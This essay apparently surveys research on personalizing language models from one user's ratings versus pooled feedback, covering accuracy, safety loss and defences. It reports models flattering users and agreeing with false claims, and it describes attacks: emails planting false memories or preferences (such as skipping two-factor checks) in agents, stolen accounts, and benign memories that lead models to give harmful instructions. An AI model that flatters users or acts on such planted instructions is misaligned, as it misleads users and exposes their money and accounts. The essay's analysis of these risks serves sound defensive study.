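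A user's own ratings could still make her model worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people in three preference datasets favored the answer that agreed more with the user. They did, but only slightly, and often most strongly when the user was right. But when the user made a mistaken moral claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. One person's feedback on her own conversations is probably more like the Chatbot Arena votes.

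Giving a model information about its user can also make it more sycophantic, without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the synthetic user before the question, and unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy with memory systems than with the plain chat history, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement, though user context didn't have this effect on GPT-5.1.

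Training a model on one person's feedback can create a loop of increasing flattery. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), flattery made people trust a model more. If Ana trusts flattering answers, she will tend to rate them well, and the next version of her model will flatter her more. Pooling wouldn't necessarily break the loop, as the GPT-4o episode showed, but a pool includes at least some people who mark flattery down.

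### A user who wants harm

Keeping each user's feedback separate does not protect against a fraudster who sincerely rewards a personal model for writing scam letters. Account security does not help either, because it only protects the fraudster's control of the account. If feedback were pooled, those ratings would be a tiny minority.

A similar attack works through an assistant's memory, without retraining. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes users who use ordinary conversation to build up a background that makes a later harmful request look justified. Such requests succeeded 3.9% of the time without memory and about 18% to 25% with it. Again, this affects any assistant that remembers its users, regardless of whose ratings trained it.

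Reach, the number of users whose model changed, is a poor measure of this danger. It is still one if the fraudster sends 1,000 letters, and the people who lose money may not use an assistant at all.

### Agents with access to email and money

If a planted preference makes an assistant recommend one travel agency, a user can still compare prices before booking. But a personal agent that books and pays may spend the money before the user sees the recommendation. Resetting the agent's memory afterwards won't get the money back or recall an email the agent has sent.

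Agents also read a lot that their owners never see. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study attacks in which a single email plants a false fact or preference in an agent's memory without the owner noticing. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a planted "preference" for skipping two-factor checks, which the agent then applies in every later session.

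The models in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments differed most on this kind of attack. Once agents had retrieved a false memory for a related task, they acted on it in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the memories meant to trigger actions, while GPT-5.5 saved 91.5%. Across all stages, the attacks' success rate ranged from 3% to 66%, so for agents the decision to save a memory matters more than any later step.

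Theft is also more damaging. The Hacker News (2026) reports that common password-stealing malware copied the configuration of a victim's OpenClaw agent, without a special module for the purpose. According to Hudson Rock, the security firm that found the case, the stolen files included the agent's memory, which probably held daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. A thief with that information could imitate the owner's tastes while adding a few false ratings.

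### One user at a time or everyone at once

The four routes differ in what they require and in whether other people's ratings would help.

| Route | What it takes | Users reached by one attack | Would pooled ratings help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | A stolen login and a few dozen ratings | One | Yes, by diluting the false ratings |
| Planted preference | A page or email that assistants read | Everyone whose assistant saves it | No, if each user has a separate memory |
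| Flattery and manipulation | No attacker | Every user who rewards it | Only partly, since a shared model can learn whom to target |
| Harmful user | That user's own ratings | One, not counting the victims | Yes, while such users are few |

To compare account takeovers with an attack on a pool, suppose an assistant has a million users (all numbers here are invented). In the pooled design, there is a 1% chance each year that someone poisons the shared model. In the per-user design, intruders take over 1% of accounts each year and poison those users' models. Either way, the expected number of users affected is 10,000 a year, and each user's risk is 1%.

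The two approaches spread the harm differently. If takeovers of individual models happen independently, the yearly number of victims will nearly always be between 9,800 and 10,200. With the pool, it is zero in 99 years out of 100 and a million in the remaining one. For bad restaurant tips, these may be about equally harmful in the long run, but a false claim in the week of an election is much worse if a million people hear it at once. The pool's one advantage after an attack is that a fault in everyone's assistant is easier to notice and one repair fixes it for everybody, whereas a company with individual models has to find 10,000 separate victims.

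Real takeover rates could be well below or above 1%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to IT Brew (2026), so the 300,000 exposed credentials IBM counted would cover about 0.04% of them. At that rate, a pool would have a smaller expected reach only if its yearly chance of being poisoned were below 0.04%. The true rate could be lower, because an exposed password doesn't always lead to a takeover, or higher, because IBM couldn't count stolen logins for services that rely on another company's sign-in. IT Brew also mentions a thief who claimed to have more than 20 million accounts, which would be about 2.5% of users.

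Account takeovers may not be independent. A flaw in the company's recovery process could let attackers into thousands of accounts in a day, and the individual design would then lose much of its advantage. If a model combines a shared base with a personal part, attackers can target either one. At the invented rates, the chance that someone poisons at least one part of Ana's model would be about 2% a year, although each attack would have less effect on the model.

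### Checking feedback from one person

Most methods for catching dishonest raters in a pool compare raters with each other, which is impossible when Ana is the only one. If her ratings suddenly change, she may have changed her mind, started a new job or lost control of her account. Four kinds of safeguard can partly replace the comparison.

The system can compare a user's new ratings with her own history. Suppose she has preferred the shorter answer in 75% of past comparisons, then picks it in only two of the next ten. If her tastes haven't changed, the chance of a result that low is about 0.04%, so the system should hold those ratings back and ask her about them. With a million users, this test would raise a manageable 400 or so false alarms each time the company ran it. But it would miss an intruder who changes her ratings slowly or votes only on a subject she has never rated. To protect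 stored memories, *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) combines checks against past behavior with records of where each item came from. These records are especially useful for outside text, because a "preference" that arrived in an email is suspicious even without a statistical test.

A developer can also ask Ana to confirm important changes. The request should go to a second device, since an intruder in her account would approve any request shown there. It should also state the exact preference to be saved. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes planted text that uses an ordinary "yes" from the user as permission to save something else. Too many requests would teach Ana to approve them without reading, so the developer would have to reserve them for matters such as payments and security. Confirmation doesn't prevent flattery, which Ana would gladly approve, or stop a harmful user.

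Gârbacea recommends a profile that users can see and reset, which helps after an attack. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognize, and clear the memory after clicking a questionable link. It also concedes that many users wouldn't know how to check. Weights are harder to inspect, but a company could keep dated copies of each user's small set of personal weights and restore the last one from before a theft. Individual models have an advantage here, because undoing a week of Ana's training doesn't affect anyone else.

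The remaining safeguard limits how far feedback can move a model, whoever supplies it. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model can serve this purpose. Under the training objective set out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), with the standard penalty, the ideal result is

new odds of an answer = old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is how much higher the answer scores than the alternative and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and a refusal otherwise, and the developer caps d at 2. With β = 1, training can raise the 1% to about 7%, however many false ratings an intruder adds. With β = 0.25, it can reach 97%.

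This works only if the reference stays fixed. If the developer retrains Ana's model every week and uses last week's version as the new reference, the odds can grow by the same factor each time. Even with β = 1, three weeks of retraining could raise the probability of the dangerous answer from 1% to 80%.

A strict limit also restricts honest personalization, since a writing style that Ana loves but the reference model uses 1% of the time couldn't rise above 7% either. A developer would want a loose limit for tone and length and a strict one for safety. The strict limit is the only one of these safeguards that also restrains a harmful user. Saved memories need a separate rule because they can change an answer without changing the model's weights. An agent could refuse to let any stored preference waive a security check or authorize a payment.

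## What learning from one person costs in accuracy and safety

A model that learns from only one user has little to learn from, because most people rate very little. PRISM is a public dataset in which people talked to language models and compared the replies. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped everyone with fewer than six PRISM conversations, and the remaining 1,287 people averaged only six each. The researchers used half of each person's data for testing, which left about three conversations to learn from. By contrast, 40 paid labelers in another dataset they used had each judged about 3,750 pairs of summaries.

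Choosing between a pooled model and a personal one means trading bias against variance. A pooled model's bias toward common tastes doesn't shrink as the pool grows, but a personal model's variance shrinks as its user makes more comparisons.

Suppose Ana picks the shorter of two answers 75% of the time, while users in general do so 60% of the time. A pooled model is off by 15 percentage points for Ana, however many people it learns from. An estimate from 20 of her own comparisons is typically off by about 10 points, and one from 200 by about 3. The estimate from her own comparisons typically becomes more accurate than the pooled one after about nine comparisons. If she picked the shorter answer 65% of the time, it would take about 90.

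Length is only one preference, and learning ten of her preferences may take roughly ten times as many comparisons. Twenty comparisons will also miss most subjects. The formula for λ* balances these same two errors and also accounts for attackers.

### Eight methods and three groups of users

The broadest comparison of the designs comes from Dong and colleagues, who tested eight methods using LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023. They included a pooled reward model, individual ones, the user embeddings of Li and colleagues, and variational preference learning. They used three datasets:

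- **P-SOUPS** has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style. At least one user dissented on practically every comparison.
- **Personal-LLM** has eight simulated users, each of them an existing reward model. At least one dissented on 87% of comparisons, but 30% or more of them did so on only 16%.
- **TL;DR** has five human annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one dissented on 49% of comparisons.

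The table shows how often four of the methods predicted a user's choice correctly, with the smallest and largest amounts of training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS, 1,000 / 50,000 comparisons | Personal-LLM, 1,000 / 100,000 | TL;DR, 1,000 / 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50% / 49% | 68% / 74% | 59% / 64% |
| Individual | 74% / 80% | 74% / 86% | 56% / 62% |
| Shared base with user embeddings | 55% / 86% | 74% / 88% | 57% / 68% |
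| Latent variable | 57% / 62% | 68% / 74% | 60% / 64% |

On P-SOUPS, the pooled model did no better than chance because the users' preferences canceled out. If half want expert language and half want plain language, the fitted score difference between the two styles is close to zero, and more data does not change that. The best method reached 86% accuracy, about 36 points more than methods that could not separate the users.

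Models trained on one user's feedback were a strong baseline. With plenty of data, the embedding method beat them by 6 points on two datasets and 2 on the third, presumably because it also learned from other users. But with 1,000 comparisons on P-SOUPS, it trailed them by 19 points, so learning from other users doesn't always help when data are scarce.

Isolation did less well with the human annotators on TL;DR, where individual models scored 2 to 3 points below the pooled model at both ends of the range. Dong and colleagues chose the five annotators who had labeled the most, so most real users would give a personal model much less data. Real users also sometimes contradict themselves, unlike the perfectly consistent simulated users. The large gains on the synthetic datasets therefore probably overstate what most users would get.

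### Learning from a handful of ratings

Dong and colleagues also tested new users of Personal-LLM who had given 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. The pooled model predicted 74% of their choices. Training it further on a new user's own comparisons lowered this slightly, to 71% to 73%. Using the most similar existing user's model gave 73% to 75%.

*Group preference optimization* (GPO) did much better. It trains a small network on many users to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. This is a form of *meta-learning*, which trains a system to adapt to many people so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, the same as individual models trained on the full data.

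This result may not carry over to real newcomers. Personal-LLM can create new users by blending the original eight users, so a network trained on those eight may already have learned the preferences that make up the new ones. On the other two datasets, with existing users, GPO never exceeded 59%. Its few-shot ability also comes from other people's feedback, so it is a form of shared-base personalization and doesn't isolate a user from that feedback.

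Cai and colleagues developed a newer form of meta-learning for people who rate little. They score an answer with a weighted sum of two shared functions, and set Ana's weights by taking a small step from a common starting point:

w(Ana) = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on Ana's comparisons)

w₀ is the starting point and α is the size of the step. The gradient is the direction in which her loss rises fastest, so a step against it makes her recorded choices more probable. During training, the system uses a tenth of each user's training data to take this step and tests the result on the rest. It then adjusts w₀ and the two shared functions so that the same step works better next time.

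On PRISM, this method correctly predicted 65.3% of choices, compared with 64.4% for an ordinary pooled model. Part of the gain came from a newer base model; with the older one that most competing methods used, the method scored 64.9%. LoRe, which fits each user's weights without this preparation, scored 63.0%, less than the pooled model. On Reddit summaries, with 100 training comparisons for each existing user, the new method scored 69.6% and the pooled model 67.8%.

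For people who had rated only a few conversations, the best personalized method improved on the pooled model by about one point. None of these methods trained a model on one person's feedback alone, which would have left even less to learn from. Someone who isolates their feedback for security should expect to lose accuracy at first, unless their tastes are unusual.

Such small differences may also matter little in practice. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, then compared the models' ranking on this task with their ranking by accuracy. The correlation was only 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to 0.37 when the researchers used the reward models to train an assistant instead.

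### Describing a person instead of collecting ratings

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with criteria for what that user would want from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human reviewers rated both kinds highly for factual accuracy, though the answers that avoided the criteria were somewhat less helpful.

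The most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. It had no information about the user, so its score mostly reflects what people want in general. Reward models built for personalization scored between 49% and 68%. Each person contributed only one question, so the test could not show how those models would improve with more ratings from the same person.

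Accuracy fell when the judges saw up to ten items from each user's history. It recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a short list of likely criteria. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the judges had the true criteria.

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 8,298 human-annotated test cases. An explicit description of the user helped models considerably in choosing the better-fitting answer, but retrieving pieces of the user's past material did not help.

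A sentence such as "Ana is a nurse and wants the dosage first" can influence a model's answers as much as many preference comparisons. An attacker who plants a false sentence in Ana's saved memories gains the same influence.

Better theory doesn't remove the need for data either. Kang notes that researchers disagree on whether personalized methods beat pooled ones, and suggests that user diversity explains the disagreement. When users are diverse enough to reveal the shared features, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If one batch of comparisons cuts the loss to a tenth, a second batch of the same size cuts it to a hundredth of its original level.

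The proof assumes that each user's favorite answer beats the runner-up by a clear margin, and it doesn't guarantee that the batches are small. In Kang's simulation of continuous learning, ten users supplied 400,000 comparisons, about 40,000 each. Mistakes became rare well before the end, but even a tenth of that would be far more than Ana will ever provide. A model that learns from one user also can't benefit from diversity among users, because that benefit depends on sharing feedback.

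### The personalization tax

Fitting a reward model to one person can damage its other abilities, an effect Dong and colleagues call the *personalization tax*. They took a reward model that others had trained to recognize safe answers and sound reasoning, then trained it further on each user's preferences. They report losses of up to 20% on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models.

Their average results also include pooled models, trained from the same starting point on everyone's preferences:

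| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 92% | 84% |
| Pooled, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% |
| Individual, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% |
| Pooled, Personal-LLM | 83% | 75% |
| Individual, Personal-LLM | 88% | 83% |
| Pooled, TL;DR | 87% | 83% |
| Individual, TL;DR | 93% | 84% |

The pooled models lost more than the individual ones on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, safety fell by 22 points with pooled feedback and 10 with individual feedback. Because the loss is larger without training on one person's taste, such training can't be the main cause, and the name "personalization tax" is misleading.

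A more likely cause is further training on the three datasets, which contain little about safety. A model can lose an earlier skill when new training changes the weights behind it. The individual models for TL;DR fit this explanation. They lost no safety, and the training seems to have changed them little, since they predicted their users' choices no better than before.

The pooled model on P-SOUPS also learned nothing useful about its users, yet it lost the most safety. Contradictory labels may have kept pushing its weights in different directions, so it never learned a consistent preference. If so, disagreement among honest users can make a pooled model less safe even without an attacker.

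This evidence is only suggestive, because the pooled and individual models may have been trained on different amounts of data, not just data from different people. A better test would add the same set of safety comparisons to every training run. If the losses disappeared, forgetting would be the cause, but if the individual models still became less safe, the cause would have to be something in the users' tastes. RewardBench measures how a reward model ranks prepared answers, so these losses don't show how often a finished assistant would give a dangerous one.

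Ana's model would probably lose little accuracy or safety at first, since 20 comparisons can't safely change a model much. The loss would grow as she rated more and the model fitted her better.

### Assistants that know their user

More recent studies tested assistants that receive information about the user along with the question. The studies found that this information can weaken a model's judgment even when all of it is true and harmless. The models' weights didn't change, so these studies can't show what training on one person's ratings would do.

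Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, sent harmful requests to five models, with and without memories of ordinary conversations. In one example, a model without memories of the user refused a dangerous request about fire. When given a memory that the user liked hiking, the same model treated the request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

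Memory increased the rate of harmful answers in every combination of model and memory system. The relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%, but the largest figure partly reflects a low starting point. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests without memory and 21% to 31% with it. For GPT-4o mini, the rate was 23% without memory and 27% to 30% with it.

The content of the memories mattered more than their number. When the researchers added conversations about one theme, such as money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly for requests on related subjects. In four of the five models, the memory system that stored more abstract notes did the least damage. Checking whether a memory was making a harmful request look innocent also reduced the problem.

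Personal information can also make advice narrower. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, listed the options that would be useful to a particular person. GPT-5.4's advice included 87% of them when it had no profile of that person, but only 34% when it had one. The omissions varied with traits such as the person's gender, age and health.

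The researchers also added profiles to math and general knowledge questions, where the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, and accuracy fell by up to 4.3%. When they reversed a preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of the answers that had leaned toward the original preference switched to the opposite one.

Some of these changes may be welcome. A user who asks for ideas may prefer five well-chosen ones to a complete list, and human reviewers did not find the answers less useful in proportion to the measured changes. Agreement with a false claim is harder to defend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that profiles increase such agreement, and they could weaken the effect but not remove it. Placing a long technical conversation between the profile and the question cut the increase from 7 percentage points to about 2.

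When a user has given too few ratings, a developer may ask a language model to judge answers on the user's behalf, which creates another risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement outright, including one to favor answers that avoid correcting a user who is factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small model on 20 such values, which they had picked because they seemed likely to cause flattery. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasized the value, and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasizing the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

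Personalization need not have these effects. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests that an assistant can adapt to how users see themselves and still offer criticism, or recognize their political views and still introduce other views.

### Remedies that bring back a shared part

The most direct remedy for lost safety is to give every user the same safety model and let it overrule personal taste:

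score = Ana's reward − K × (estimated chance that the answer is unsafe)

This is the penalty from Lin and Brown's model, but here the developer applies it. If Ana's rewards range from −5 to 5 and the safety estimates are correct, setting K to 12 keeps unsafe answers from ranking first, whether the ratings come from Ana or an intruder.

But if the safety model learns from everyone's ratings, strangers can change it for everyone. Suppose false ratings lower the estimate for one kind of dangerous answer from 1 to 0.4. The penalty falls from 12 to 4.8. If Ana's reward model scores such an answer at 5, its score after the penalty is now 0.2, so it outranks a safe answer she feels neutral about. False ratings in the other direction would make assistants refuse harmless requests.

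Keeping the personal model close to the pooled one has the same difficulty. Suppose the pooled model counts as much as 20 of Ana's comparisons. After she has made 20 comparisons on a subject, her model is halfway between the pooled estimate and the estimate from her comparisons alone. After 180, the pooled estimate has a weight of one tenth. On subjects she has never rated, her model matches the pooled one.

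Since Ana rarely rates dangerous answers, this pull toward the pooled model preserves what was learned about safety from pooled feedback, along with any poison in it. A stronger pull would reduce the accuracy and safety lost through personalization but keep more of the poison.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by tying personal models to something that users' ratings can't change. It could keep each model close to a fixed one that trusted staff have trained and tested, or add the same few thousand checked safety comparisons to every user's training data. The second approach would directly address forgetting, if forgetting causes the losses from personalization. It may do less against manipulation, since adding safety data helped little in the experiments on users whom a chatbot could win over with harmful answers.

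The checked data would still be shared, so a dishonest employee who altered it could affect every user. But a company can identify everyone with access to a few thousand comparisons, review each change and restore an old copy, which it can't do with millions of anonymous ratings. Honest people also agree most about safety, so a small group of trusted raters can represent everyone better on safety than on taste.

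Fixed limits don't learn from ratings at all, so false ratings can't change them. They work best for actions that software can recognize, such as payments, and less well for judging whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous.

Asking the model to reconsider takes fewer resources but only partly works. Wang and colleagues had models first decide whether the question required the personal information. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 16% to 91%, but the share of useful options mentioned rose only from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% without personal information. This remedy adds no shared component trained on ratings, but leaves most of the narrowing in place.

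### What pooling costs people with unusual tastes

Average accuracy doesn't show how much worse pooling works for some users. User 8, one of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM, agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The table compares this user with the five users the pooled model served best.

| Method | Users 1–5, average | User 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 82% | 35% |
| Individual | 83% | 71% |
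| Shared base with user embeddings | 86% | 57% |
| Latent variable | 82% | 35% |

Even without an attacker, the pooled model was less accurate than a coin toss for user 8, and an individual model doubled the accuracy. Individual models made almost no difference on average for users 1 to 5, so nearly all of the improvement went to the three users whose tastes the pool represented less well.

The embedding method had the best average accuracy but recovered only part of what user 8 lost. The latent-variable method matched the pooled model's accuracy for all eight users, to the nearest percentage point, as would be expected if it had stopped using its personal part. Kim and Kim found this failure in the same method.

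A developer can try to help such users by giving them more influence over the shared components. Cai and colleagues do this by increasing the weight of users whose choices the model still predicts badly after adapting to them. Their settings give a weight of 0.73 to a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold and 0.27 to one whose loss is 0.5 below it.

This is the reverse of trimming, which discards the comparisons that fit worst. A fake account with preferences unlike anyone else's would also be hard to predict, so the method could give it nearly three times the influence of an ordinary user. Cai and colleagues did not test it against attackers. The benefit was also small, as the extra weight raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2% to 37.9%.

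With few test comparisons per person, some users will score badly by chance, so that low figure doesn't prove that a tenth of people have tastes the model can't learn. If a model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. Personal-LLM gives firmer evidence of harm to a minority, but its users are simulated.

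The drawbacks of isolation therefore depend on the person. Someone with common tastes gives up little by staying in the pool, and a model trained only on 20 of their comparisons may predict badly, so their main reason to leave is the risk of strangers' false ratings. Someone like user 8 has a reason to leave even if nobody attacks the pool. But user 8's individual model had far more data than a newcomer would supply, and neither design will work well for a newcomer with similar tastes until they have rated enough answers.
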